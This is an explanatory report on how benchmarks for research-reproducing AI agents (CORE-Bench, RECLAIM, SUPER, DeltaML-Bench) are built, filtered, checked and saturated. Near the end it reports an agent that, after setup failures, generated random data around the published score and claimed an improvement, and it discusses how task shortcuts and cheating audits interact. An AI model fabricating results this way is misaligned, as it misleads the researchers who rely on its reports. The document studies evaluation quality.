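CORE-Bench's Hard level and RECLAIM are meant to test, in part, whether agents can install the software, which becomes harder as old versions disappear. Freezing everything would remove that part of the test. A builder could keep it by giving agents a stored copy of the package index from a chosen date. The agents would still have to work out which versions work together, but they would always have the same ones to choose from.

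The agent's software also needs a fixed version. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with two versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and accuracy was about 40% higher with the older one. With the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much text. Anyone who knew only the model's name could have mistaken the difference in accuracy for a change in the benchmark.

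### How agents saturated CORE-Bench

In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 21% at CORE-Bench's Hard level with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues had adapted for the benchmark. The same model scored 7% with AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold.

Newer models didn't always score higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for the later GPT-5, both using CORE-Agent. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51%, and one pass through the tasks cost $412.

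*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted in December 2025 by the Princeton team behind CORE-Bench, describes a large jump in Claude Opus 4.5's score within days. The team had just reported 42% for the model in CORE-Agent when the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them it did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team checked his results and got 78%.

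Carlini had also found grading errors. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so even a rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Some questions were also vague and had more than one reasonable answer. The team marked the model's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and dropped the task with the dead dataset link. The model's score rose to 95%, with only two failed tasks remaining.

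The score rose 74 points, from 21% to 95%. Of these, 21 points came with the move from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, 36 with the change of scaffold and 17 with the corrected grading. This division is rough because the team had rebuilt CORE-Agent in the meantime. The effect of the scaffold also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 4.1 scored about nine points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

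Most of the faults had gone unnoticed because early agents rarely got far enough to expose them. An agent that can't install the libraries never reaches the badly worded question. Nadgir and colleagues later examined the logs of stronger agents and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks:

| Error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected valid answers | 7 |
| Nobody could solve the task | 4 |
| The question was unclear or wrong | 3 |
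| The reference result was wrong | 1 |

They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, four of which were among the 15 with errors. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem. The answer to one question was the label of a blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colors. The answer to another was a count that an agent could get from an existing data file without running the study's code. Correcting only the grading errors, which had lowered scores, didn't make the 95% figure reliable because the shortcuts could raise scores.

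Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The benchmark was still saturated, with several agents missing at most one task. Scores still depended on the scaffold, since GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 95% in Codex CLI but 51% in CORE-Agent.

Developers can also tune scaffolds to a public benchmark by studying where agents fail, even if the model never trains on the tasks. To see whether the high scores carried over to new material, Nadgir and colleagues tested 12 agent setups on 19 other tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Two setups solved all 19, so tuning to the public tasks doesn't seem to explain the saturation. The result doesn't rule out that the models had memorized the papers. With only 19 tasks, the 95% interval for the true success rate of an agent that solves them all extends down to 83%.

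### Yearly rebuilding and comparison across years

A new set of papers each year would reduce contamination and replace tasks whose links no longer work. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues suggested periodic updates, and Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that builders can repeat its selection process with new papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model screens the candidates, so people need to check only the selected pool.

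Rebuilding a saturated benchmark doesn't necessarily make it harder. Ten of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 were new to the benchmark, and the best agents solved those as well. If agents can handle a whole type of task, newer papers alone won't make the benchmark hard again. The builder would have to change the task, for example by withholding code or allowing longer experiments.

The main drawback of a new set is that its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The mix of papers can change an agent's score even if its ability stays the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of RECLAIM's 34 Run papers, 9 of its 33 Retrain papers and 4 of its 33 Reimplement papers, or 27% overall. Salunkhe and colleagues chose nearly equal numbers of papers for each tier, but Retrain papers were the most common type at the conference and Reimplement papers the least. If a later set followed the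 conference's proportions, the same success rates would give an overall score of about 30%. Reporting each tier separately avoids this problem.

Chance also affects the comparison. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 27% and takes two tests, each with 100 different papers. The standard error of the difference between its scores is √(2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 100), or about 6 percentage points. The scores could differ by 12 points by chance, so a rise from 27% to 35% would be weak evidence of progress.

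One remedy is to run the same agent on the old and new sets to judge whether the new papers are harder. The agent should use a model with downloadable weights, because companies withdraw older models. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available only until June 2027. Three of the four models in RECLAIM have downloadable weights, so researchers could keep using those three as a reference.

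Another option is to prepare a hidden set at the same time as the public one. CORE-Bench chose a second group of papers for this and planned to use it once an agent passed 80% on the first. The papers are public, so a model may have trained on them, but developers can't tune their agents to the hidden tasks. RECLAIM could add a similar set from the same conference, since it screened only 1,000 of the 3,414 eligible papers.

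Nadgir and colleagues object to replacing a benchmark as soon as accuracy levels off. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high effort but cost about 60% less. In repeated tests, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32% in their answers. A saturated benchmark can therefore still help people compare costs and study reliability, although it can't show how agents will do on papers they haven't seen.

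Keeping the old set frozen and adding a new one each year is probably best. Running agents on both sets would also help estimate contamination. Suppose a reference model trained before either set appeared scores 30% on the old papers and 28% on the new ones. A newer model, trained after the old papers came out but before the new ones, scores 60% and 50%. The new papers seem slightly harder, which accounts for about two points of the newer model's ten-point drop. The other eight could come from memorization, but with 100 papers in each set, a gap that small could also be chance.

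## Filtering for access to artifacts and for runtime

A list of recent papers with links to code still contains many that no agent could reproduce. Some depend on data that only approved researchers may download, and others need more computing than a benchmark's budget allows. Builders try to remove these papers automatically, because checking SUPER's 5,915 repositories by hand at 20 minutes each would take almost 2,000 hours. People then check only the remaining papers, which form the candidate pool.

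### Testing access by fetching the files

A paper that lists its data as available may offer a download link, an application form or just an e-mail address. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues count an artifact as available only if a software tool can fetch it. This rules out anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission, as well as anything the authors never published. They also exclude papers whose experiment depends on a paid or closed interface, such as a commercial language model's API.

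This test suits agents, which usually can't sign a form or wait a week for a reply. Human testers can request access when they need it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did so whenever the code required it, while running code from 27 repositories for language-model safety benchmarks. An agent might be unable to run the code in those cases.

A person or program should also open each link. Chu and colleagues checked 198 links that Papers With Code had marked as official, looking for repositories matched to the wrong paper and for empty repositories, and found three errors. Being able to open a repository is still weak evidence of its quality. About 87% of the safety-benchmark papers had an accessible repository, but only 39% of the repositories ran without changes.

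Even when a builder is willing to pay for an interface, the cost of a run depends on the provider's prices, and the provider can change or withdraw the service. Chu and colleagues describe how version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library broke code that hadn't specified an older version. Salunkhe and colleagues wanted costs they could cap and measure in GPU time, so they excluded paid and closed interfaces, which removed 15 of the 200 papers they examined by hand.

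### What RECLAIM's classifier found

Salunkhe and colleagues applied the access test with a classifier, an agent they built on the language model MiniMax-M2.7. They ran it on 1,000 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers. It read each paper's source text and any supplementary files, and it had ten tools for searching GitHub and Hugging Face, fetching web pages and opening the supplement.

The classifier checked whether each paper's code, datasets and weights were available, and whether the datasets were standard public benchmarks. For each of these four checks, it recorded what a tool had found. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, the record lists the main script, a working download link for the dataset, and the Hugging Face page with the base model's weights.

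A short program then turned the answers into a tier. It added one point for missing weights, two for missing code, and three for missing data unless the dataset was a standard one. Papers with zero points went into the Run tier, those with one into Retrain, and those with two into Reimplement. A total of three could mean that both code and weights were missing or that only the data was. A paper without code or weights could still go into Reimplement if its data was available, but a paper with missing data was blocked because an agent would have nothing to run the experiment on.

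The classifier fully verified 687 of the 1,000 papers:

| Result | Share of the 687 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights available (Run) | 33% | 227 |
| Weights missing (Retrain) | 44% | 302 |
| Code missing (Reimplement) | 13% | 89 |
| Blocked by a missing artifact | 5% | 34 |
| Not an empirical paper | 5% | 34 |

These percentages leave out the 313 papers that the classifier didn't fully verify, and papers with scattered or incomplete releases may be harder to verify. A benchmark builder should therefore start from the counts per 1,000 papers, which are about 227 with a confirmed complete release and about 529 with at least code and data. The true totals are probably higher, since some of the 313 likely had usable releases.

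A program can confirm that a file exists by downloading it, but confirming that a file doesn't exist is harder because code may sit on an author's personal page or under a different project name. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.5, search the web again for the code of papers in the Reimplement tier. When the classifier reported that a missing artifact made one of these papers impossible to reproduce, two more agents looked for another route to the result. The builders rejected the paper only if both agents failed, which kept two papers that would otherwise have been rejected.

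A file can also download successfully but disagree with the paper. For seven RECLAIM papers, the released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the one in the paper. An agent that relies on that file will measure the wrong thing. The access test can't detect this because the file is available.

### The MIMIC-III task in DeltaML-Bench

Credentialed medical data is a difficult case for any access rule because it costs nothing and many researchers use it, yet an agent can't download it directly. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) holds records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. It is available under "credentialed access" on PhysioNet, a website that distributes medical research data. According to MIMIC's instructions, researchers must take a course on human-subjects research, apply for credentials and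 sign a data use agreement. Approval may take several business days.

Moukpe and colleagues required publicly accessible artifacts for DeltaML-Bench and discarded repositories whose datasets were inaccessible, but the benchmark includes a task called "pwc_mimic_iii_fld". Screeners had 15 to 20 minutes per repository. Someone without credentials couldn't have obtained MIMIC-III in that time, so the paper behind this task would have failed RECLAIM's test.

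The builders of DeltaML-Bench may have understood "publicly accessible" more loosely, which would be a common reading. *MultiBench* (2021), a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of data, calls MIMIC-III "freely-available" but also states that MultiBench's builders have no right to redistribute it.

Even with a looser definition, distributing the task is a problem because DeltaML-Bench's containers include the datasets. PhysioNet's agreement forbids users to share access to the data with anyone else. The rule also covers derived datasets, which *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2022) asks people to share on PhysioNet under the same agreement. A team with credentials could therefore prepare the task for itself but couldn't publish the container. The team would also have to consider where the agent sends the records it reads, since a commercial model runs on its provider's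 computers.

The task might instead use a substitute for the full database. YAIB, a benchmark for predictions about intensive-care patients, includes a demo version of MIMIC-III in its repository. DeltaML-Bench's results give some reason to suspect such a substitution. In four six-hour runs, GPT-5 with the builders' own scaffold beat the published baseline every time, by an average of 96%. For a gain that large, the agent must have removed nearly all the error if the metric is an error, or started from a baseline of at most 51% if it is an accuracy, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Either is possible, but different data or a different evaluation would explain the result more easily.

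A builder who wants clinical papers can release everything except the data. *EHR-Complex* (2026) tests agents on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. Its builders plan to share the task definitions and scoring code, while each user obtains the records from PhysioNet. This keeps the patients' protections in place and lets the benchmark cover medicine, but far fewer people can run the tasks. Preparing the records can also be slow. Processing MIMIC-III's raw tables for *MultiBench* took one to two weeks of computing.

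### SUPER's automated filter

*SUPER* shows that a benchmark builder can do a lot of filtering before anyone opens a repository. Its filter produced the 604 automatically generated tasks, while the 45 expert tasks came from people reviewing repositories sampled from the same source.

A script first tried to clone each of the 5,915 repositories, meaning to download a full copy. It discarded a repository if the cloning failed, if there was no README, or if the code imported a package from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-4o then answered four questions about each of the others:

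1. Does the README or code explicitly mention one of about 30 well-known datasets that the repository can run on?
2. Can the code run on an ordinary processor (CPU), even slowly, without a graphics processor?
3. Does it work with one of ten families of models available in small sizes, such as BERT, T5 or GPT-2?
4. Does the README give an example of a command that starts an experiment, and which file does it run?

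The model gave a reason for each answer so that a person could check the answers quickly. Of the repositories, 1,006 (17%) got a yes to all four questions.

GPT-4o then read each README and wrote a task based on it. The builders told it to skip any repository whose README had no example to build on. They also dropped a task if the script it named didn't exist or wasn't a Python or Bash file. This left 604 tasks, one per repository, or about 10% of the original list. The builders sampled 100 tasks and judged 81 feasible. The most common problem in the other 19 was missing resources, including dead or gated dataset links.

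The order of the steps saves money. Cloning a repository and searching its imports costs almost nothing, while each README read by a language model adds to the bill. Running the code is the slowest check, so it comes last, when the fewest repositories remain.

Each of these simple rules removes some usable papers. The script rejects a repository that imports OpenAI's package, even if the code needs it only for one optional comparison. It would also miss code that contacts the same service through an ordinary web request. For the CPU question, GPT-4o had to reject repositories that rely on LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources, even though LoRA can run on a CPU. The builders call the filter conservative and expect that many rejected repositories would have made good tasks.

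The dataset question keeps repositories that use famous benchmarks and drops those that introduce their own data, however well they document it. This bias is acceptable in SUPER's automatic set, which is meant for developing agents. In a set meant to represent research as a whole, it would make research look more uniform than it is.

### CORE-Bench's ten criteria

Siegel and colleagues could start from working code because Code Ocean's capsules already include their software. They estimated that testing a paper from elsewhere can take a few hours, which made checking about a hundred papers from several fields impractical. They still applied ten criteria:

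| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| The capsule belongs to a publicly accessible paper | The benchmark concerns published research |
| The field is computer science, medicine or social science | Scores can be compared between fields |
| The code is in Python or R | Scores can be compared between languages |
| There is a README | Most real repositories have one |
| The code runs in under 45 minutes on Code Ocean | The builders had limited time and hardware |
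| A fairly simple command reproduces the results | The task can describe in English how to run the code |
| File names, figures or tables label the results | Questions can refer to a particular result |
| Results vary little between runs | A person can verify the answer |
| The capsule is smaller than 10 GB | The builders had limited resources |
| The results can be reproduced on a local machine | The code works outside Code Ocean |

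Of 5,090 capsules, 90 (1.8%) met all the conditions. The share that worked is higher, because the restrictions on field and language also removed many that did.

Several of the criteria make questions easier to write and have little to do with whether an agent could reproduce the paper. Research code often needs a series of scripts run in the right order, with a person inspecting the output in between. Such a capsule fails the rule about simple commands even if every script works. Capsules with unlabeled results also fail the criteria, although finding the right number in a messy output folder is part of a researcher's job. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many real papers wouldn't qualify, but they accepted this so that a capable agent could reach a high score. They compare their choice to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people confirmed was solvable.

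The README criterion probably removed the fewest hard cases. It only requires that a README exist, and many READMEs don't explain the code's purpose or outputs.

### Runtime limits

An experiment that takes a month is useless in a benchmark, since researchers will want to repeat it for every new agent. The four benchmarks set very different limits:

| Benchmark | Longest experiment allowed | What the agent receives |
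|---|---|---|
| SUPER | 10 minutes on a CPU, including installation | 30 minutes for running commands |
| CORE-Bench | 45 minutes on Code Ocean's machines | A $4 limit on model costs in the first tests |
| DeltaML-Bench | 24 hours of estimated training on one GPU | 6 or 12 hours with one H100 |
| RECLAIM | 96 H100-hours | 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on the paper |

An H100-hour is one hour on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centers. RECLAIM's limit of 96 H100-hours would allow four days on one processor or 12 hours on eight.

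Short experiments make a benchmark accessible to researchers with small budgets. The compute for one SUPER task costs two or three cents, so nearly all of the expense comes from the language model. At the $2 per H100-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, using a full 96-hour grant in RECLAIM would cost $192. RECLAIM's 100 grants total 2,552 hours, or about $5,100 for each agent tested.

But even short runs add up. Siegel and colleagues estimated that evaluating an agent on CORE-Bench one task at a time would take more than 20 days. They wrote software that spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours. This works because the tasks are independent and don't need scarce hardware.

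The agent should have more time than the experiment needs, because its first attempt will often fail. SUPER's agents can run commands for three times as long as the longest permitted experiment. DeltaML-Bench can accept a paper with an estimated training time of 24 hours, but it gives the agent at most 12. The agent's H100 may be faster than the processor used for the estimate, and the agent can try a smaller change or stop training early. But on the longest tasks, an agent trying to improve the original model might not have time to train it even once.

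A uniform limit also affects papers unequally. NatureBench gives agents four hours for every task and attributes 24.4% of failed runs to too little time or budget. Salunkhe and colleagues set a separate compute allocation for each paper and found that agents used only 18.5% of it. In the most expensive group, agents used 6.2% and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

Despite this, RECLAIM's grants may not be too generous. The four models tested didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini, and a stronger agent that gets further into the work may need more of its grant. Cutting the grants would also hurt agents that make a reasonable mistake and start again.

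The same results suggest that lowering the runtime limit to save money will probably also make a benchmark easier. The average score was 4.8 out of 10 on papers with the smallest grants and 2.5 on those with the largest. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that expensive papers are more complex, since they more often need a full training run. Missing code must also explain part of the gap, because eight of the 12 most expensive papers have no released code and none belongs to the Run tier.

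### Estimating the computing a paper needs

To apply a limit, a builder has to know how long an experiment takes without running it. When a paper gives its hardware and running time, the calculation is simple:

H100-hours = number of GPUs × hours × conversion factor

SharpZO reports 12.7 minutes, or 0.212 hours, on one A100, an older Nvidia processor. Salunkhe and colleagues count an A100-hour as 0.32 H100-hours, so the estimate is 1 × 0.212 × 0.32, or about 0.07 H100-hours. The conversion factor is approximate because the speed difference between two processors depends on the code.

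Most papers don't give enough information for this. Only 20 of RECLAIM's 100 estimates came directly from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues worked out the others, mostly from experimental details such as model size and the amount of data. Of the 200 papers they examined by hand, they flagged 50 to have their computing estimates reviewed, and an arithmetic check led them to revise 13. After this review, three papers exceeded the 96-hour limit and were replaced with papers that needed less computing.

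Grouping papers into broad runtime ranges makes small errors in the estimates harmless. SharpZO gets eight hours, more than 100 times its estimate, and would get the same if the true figure were ten times higher. But at least three papers with estimates of exactly eight hours also get eight. An agent working on one of these has no time for a failed run, and the limit also includes the model's reasoning time while a processor is reserved. Setting each limit as a multiple of the estimate, with a minimum for papers with the shortest estimates, would avoid this.

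Salunkhe and colleagues' estimates also suggest that a moderate limit excludes fewer papers than one might expect. Half of the 620 papers that passed the access test needed less than four H100-hours, or about $8, for the chosen experiment. But these estimates cover one carefully selected result per paper, and repeating everything in the paper would cost far more.

How a builder samples within the limit also matters. Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the papers by estimated compute time and took the shortest first within each group. In the shortest group of Retrain papers, all 13 they picked had an estimate of zero, while the median for the 215 eligible papers was one hour. Choosing at random within each group would have added little compute time here and given a more typical set.

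### Making an experiment smaller

Builders can keep a paper that needs a lot of compute by choosing a smaller version of its experiment. SUPER uses small models, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, and limits runs to settings like ten examples or one epoch (a single pass through the data). RECLAIM's builders choose from the experiments a paper already reports, taking the least compute-intensive one that still supports its main claim. For SharpZO, that experiment is a test on one set of satellite images, with a published accuracy of 79.42%.

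The two methods produce different kinds of reference results. The original paper reports a result for the smaller experiment that RECLAIM uses, so an agent's result is evidence about whether the published claim holds. A model trained on ten examples has no published score, so SUPER has to get one by running an expert's solution. An agent can match that score exactly without showing anything about the paper's findings.

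This trade-off is reasonable for SUPER, which tests whether agents can set up and run unfamiliar code. Its builders argue that the restrictions often make this harder. An agent must find where the program loads its data to limit the run to ten examples, and must remove the commands that send work to a GPU. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o solved 27% of the small problems about data and 73% of those about running on a CPU.

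Shrinking an experiment becomes a problem when it removes what the benchmark is supposed to test. For example, a run with one small model can't support a paper's claim that a training method helps large models more than small ones, even if the result matches the paper's number. The same applies to research on saving memory or coordinating many processors, because the difficulties may disappear at a small scale. In DeltaML-Bench, the agent must beat a score from the full experiment, so the builder can't shrink the evaluation without first measuring a new baseline.

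Very small experiments can also hide mistakes. With ten test examples, accuracy can take only 11 values, so two quite different models could easily get the same score. One epoch of training may leave a model close to random guessing, so that the wrong learning rate gives almost the same score as the right one.

A builder can check whether an experiment is large enough to reveal a mistake by making the mistake deliberately. For example, if the task specifies a new optimizer, the builder runs the small experiment once with the new optimizer and once with the old one. If both results fall within the benchmark's tolerance for a correct answer, the experiment is too small and needs more examples or longer training. The check adds one run per task, which takes little time when each run is under ten minutes.

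Using released weights also saves computing, but it changes what the agent tests. An agent that evaluates a finished model can confirm the model's reported score, but not that the training method would produce such a model again. RECLAIM separates many of these cases into Run and Retrain tiers, though the division isn't exact. SharpZO is in the Run tier because the base model's weights are public, even though its method still has to adjust the model's prompts.

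### Research that the filters remove

Access rules remove much of clinical medicine, along with other work on personal or commercial data. The ban on paid interfaces removes studies of closed models, which include many of the most capable ones. This affects some subjects more, such as attacks on chatbots, where researchers often want to test the commercial systems that people use.

Runtime limits mainly exclude large-scale training. Moukpe and colleagues note that DeltaML-Bench doesn't represent experiments that need several connected machines or weeks of computing. RECLAIM's higher limit of 96 H100-hours admits more experiments, but is still far too low for training a large language model from scratch. SUPER has the strictest rules, which exclude any repository that depends on a graphics processor, and therefore most recent work on large models.

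CORE-Bench's practical restrictions on programming language and size exclude simulations written in C++ or Fortran and studies of very large image collections. RECLAIM excludes theoretical papers because they have no experiment to reproduce.

A high score on these benchmarks therefore applies mostly to research with open data, modest hardware needs and code that produces a numerical result in a few steps. Builders can show what they excluded by publishing how many papers each filter removed and from which fields. Salunkhe and colleagues do part of this by reporting the shares of complete and incomplete releases in the whole conference sample, so readers can adjust the results to that mix. A builder could also run the filters once with a higher compute limit and list the extra papers that pass, without turning them into tasks.

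## Checking that the code reproduces the published result

A repository can pass the filters for access and runtime and still crash or give the wrong number. Benchmark builders therefore test the remaining repositories, and some tests are much stronger than others. A start-up check confirms that a repository installs and its main script begins to run. An end-to-end check runs the whole experiment and compares the final number with the published one.

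### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The repository installs | Missing or conflicting libraries | Missing data, errors in the code |
| Training starts | Unavailable data, missing files, code that won't use the graphics processor | Later crashes, missing evaluation code |
| The run finishes | Late crashes, underestimated running times | A wrong final number |
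| The number matches the paper | Unreported steps, wrong settings, the wrong dataset | A match that came from luck |
| Repeated runs match | Results that depend on chance | An error that every run repeats |
| The authors confirm the setup | Misreadings of what the paper meant | Mistakes the authors don't know about |

A repository that installs on one machine may not install on another. Salunkhe and colleagues ran RECLAIM on Nvidia GH200 machines, whose main processors use a different instruction set from those in most servers. One of the models they tested, MiniMax-M2.7, failed to build the software in eight runs on Run papers. Five of those failures came from packages with no prebuilt version for that processor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into the same missing versions and got around one by building the package from source. A benchmark builder should therefore test installation on the kind of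 machine the agents will use.

A successful start is also weak evidence that the experiment will work. RECLAIM's agents tried a small version of the experiment before the full one in 45 of the 73 runs that reproduced the result (62%) and in 148 of 299 failed runs (49%). The agents ran these trials themselves, but a benchmark builder's checks would have the same purpose.

Checking that the run finishes is a better test, and for some purposes it's enough. *SUPER* has no reference results for its 604 automatically generated tasks, so it checks only whether a key script ran without an error. Agents ranked in mostly the same order on these tasks as on the ones with expert solutions, so the check is useful for comparing agents during development. But a script can finish without an error even if it used the wrong learning rate or the wrong data.

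Many runs finish but don't reproduce the published results. Muttakin and colleagues tested a sample of software-engineering artifacts, and only about a third of those that ran in full reproduced the original results. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with two.

A single run may match the published result by luck, so Siegel and colleagues ran the code for each CORE-Bench paper three times. Repeated runs also help when authors have reported only the best of several attempts, because the published score then falls at or above the top of the range from the repeated runs. However, repetition can't reveal a consistent mistake, such as a script that loads the wrong test set every time.

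Only a paper's authors can say what they meant by an ambiguous sentence, but relying on their help can shrink a benchmark. PaperBench's builders received help for fewer than half of the papers they asked about. Authors can also be wrong about their own code, especially if they haven't run it since publication, so their confirmation is most useful alongside a complete run.

### DeltaML-Bench's start-up check

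Moukpe and colleagues had about 380 candidates after their automatic filters. They gave workers 15 to 20 minutes per repository to follow the README, install the libraries and find the dataset. The workers also had to confirm that training could start on a single graphics processor. They discarded a repository if they hit a critical error such as a missing module, couldn't start training, couldn't get the data, or estimated that training would take more than 24 hours. This left 48 tasks, about 13% of the candidates.

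In the screening that Moukpe and colleagues describe, workers checked only that training started, so they had no final score to compare with the paper's. The "48 reproducible tasks" that passed may therefore not reproduce the published results.

The same group's public table, *aria repo benchmark*, gives more detail on 58 checked entries. It is probably the record of this screening, because it includes all 48 DeltaML-Bench tasks, but the group doesn't describe it that way. The table has columns for the training time, a notebook, whether the code ran, and the worker's notes, but none for the score that the run reached. Yet the group's example script uses the label "Reproducible" when it prints whether the code ran.

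The workers used short checks to estimate how long full experiments would take. One task uses GatedGCN+, a network for graph data, on a version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The worker timed a pass through the data at about 157 seconds and multiplied by 200 passes to get roughly nine hours. In 20 minutes, the worker could have seen at most seven of those passes, so the estimate is useful for applying a time limit but not for predicting how accurate the trained model will be.

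Some notes describe a different experiment from the one in the task:

- For the MIMIC-III task, the worker noted that the data required a training course. The worker ran the model on the Goodwin dataset, which was already in the repository.
- For EMCAD, a method for outlining structures in medical images, the task uses a set of colonoscopy images called Kvasir-SEG. The worker found no instructions for that dataset and ran the code on another one, Synapse.
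- For CycleNet, a forecasting method, the task is to predict electricity use 192 steps ahead. The worker couldn't find that setting and used 336 steps.

The first note partly explains how a task with restricted data passed the screening. Training did start, but on other data. The note doesn't show which data the agents later received. This still matters because the published error for this task is 0.444, while GPT-5's average gain of 96% implies an error of about 0.018.

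A fourth note covers ABNet, an image classifier. The worker reported that training completed but that the testing code needed changes or was missing something, perhaps the model. An agent would have to repair that code before it could compare its accuracy with the published figure. This could make a good task, but the builder should know about the fault before interpreting an agent's failure.

The workers also seem to have applied the time limit unevenly. Seven of the table's 55 distinct entries didn't become tasks, and four of those seven had time estimates between 36 hours and five days. But the final benchmark includes an anomaly-detection task estimated at eight hours for each of 11 folders, or 88 hours if a full run needs them all. It also includes a line-detection task that took eight hours per pass because the code trained on the CPU "for some reason". Moukpe and colleagues may have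 fixed these problems later or chosen smaller experiments.

The place where workers ran the code matters too. Many of the table's links lead to notebooks on Google Colab, an online service for running code, whereas the agents worked in containers with an H100. NeuralWalker passed the screening with a note that the code worked after the worker installed micromamba, a package manager. In one run on that task, Claude Sonnet 4 ran into two missing modules and several data-shape errors. About four and a half hours in, it found that even loading PyTorch, the main machine-learning library, made the system hang. It then generated random data centered on the published error and reported a large improvement, which the auditors rejected.

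The agent may have caused the hang itself, for example by leaving earlier jobs running, but a builder can rule out a faulty container only by testing the repository inside it. Moukpe and colleagues found repeated technical failures in 89% of the runs they flagged for this kind of cheating, though they caution that this doesn't prove the failures caused the cheating. If the failures did cause it, better software checks would also give agents fewer occasions to cheat.

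At the 25% rate in Arvan and colleagues' study, someone could reproduce 12 of the 48 published scores with the released code. At the 86% rate that Gundersen and colleagues found for at least partial reproduction, the number would be 41. Those studies covered eight and seven papers, respectively, so neither gives a reliable estimate. The wide range is a good reason to run the code to the end.

For some tasks this would have taken little extra time. Workers estimated that full training would take five minutes or less for at least six of the 48 tasks, including a method for predicting drug toxicity that needed about five minutes for 100 passes. A builder could run all the short experiments during the first visit and leave the longer ones running overnight.

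### How SUPER checked its expert solutions

*SUPER* put much more work into each of its 45 expert tasks. Its builders used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to hire people who had experience running machine-learning experiments. Applicants first completed a pilot task that the builders had already solved, so the builders could compare both the method and the result with their own.

Each expert then submitted four things:

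1. A notebook containing the complete solution.
2. The answers, such as the accuracy on a validation set.
3. The commit of the repository they had used.
4. The final versions of all the packages they had installed.

The builders checked that every solution followed the task, ran in the benchmark's own environment and recorded every choice the instructions had left open. They also ran each experiment several times and required the results to agree within 0.01. If something was wrong, they asked the expert for a correction or fixed it themselves. They discarded solutions that wouldn't run in that environment, including any that needed a different version of Python.

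This procedure would have caught several of the problems described in DeltaML-Bench's notes. An expert who ran the wrong dataset would have failed the review, and one who found no working evaluation code couldn't have submitted an answer without repairing it. Moving from Colab to the benchmark's environment would also have exposed differences between the two.

SUPER still skips two checks in the table, confirmation by the papers' authors and comparison with the published number. Most of its experiments are too small to have a published number. The comparison matters more for DeltaML-Bench, because its agents have to beat the published score.

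ReproduceBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues extended, comes closer to what DeltaML-Bench needs. Its builders reran every experiment, so they could compare an agent's result with what the official code achieved. If a rerun's result differs from the published one, a benchmark builder can drop the paper or use the measured result.

### Unlikely scores in DeltaML-Bench

Moukpe and colleagues published the average gain for each task, so readers can test some results against the recorded baselines. A run's gain is the percentage by which the agent beat the published score, or zero if it didn't. The recorded baselines seem mostly right, since eight of the nine mentioned in the DeltaML-Bench paper match the table of checked repositories.

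The Stanford Cars task asks agents to improve ProMetaR, a method for adapting a model that handles images and text. The published score is 76.72. Claude Sonnet 4 gained an average of 11.913% over two 12-hour runs with ARG, the scaffold that Moukpe and colleagues built. Only one of the two runs beat the baseline, so its gain must have been twice the average, or 23.8%:

76.72 × 1.238 = 95.0

A jump from 77% to 95% would be remarkable if the agent had kept the paper's protocol. Moukpe and colleagues call the baseline an accuracy, but the table of checked repositories lists it as a harmonic mean. In research on this kind of method, that usually means the harmonic mean of accuracy on categories the model has trained on and accuracy on categories it hasn't seen. It is high only when both accuracies are high. Even with a perfect score on the car categories used in training, the agent would have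 needed 90.5% on the unseen ones to reach a harmonic mean of 95.0%.

The most likely explanation is that the run measured something easier. The agent may have trained on labeled pictures of every type of car and reported ordinary accuracy. This is an inference from the numbers, because the run logs that Moukpe and colleagues describe in detail come from other tasks. Alternatively, the images may have been split differently into training and test sets. The worker who screened this repository found the dataset's official website down and used a copy from GitHub.

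The auditors didn't flag the run. They check for signs of real training, such as saved models, falling error and use of the dataset, and for made-up results. An agent that honestly trained a model under the wrong protocol could pass all of these checks.

The same calculation turns up other suspicious scores. The four below Stanford Cars in this table come from GPT-5 with ARG, also in two 12-hour runs:

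| Task | Published score | Average gain | What the gain implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 76.72% harmonic mean | 11.9%, one successful run | 95.0% in that run |
| Astock | 69.48% accuracy | 43.9%, two successful runs | 99.98% on average |
| MNIST with GatedGCN+ | 98.712% accuracy | 30.7% | At least 129% in one run |
| UCR Anomaly Archive | 0.7489 AUC | 44.6%, one successful run | An AUC of 1.42 |
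| Tiny-ImageNet with PRO-DSC | 0.698 accuracy | 49.9%, one successful run | An accuracy of 1.39 |

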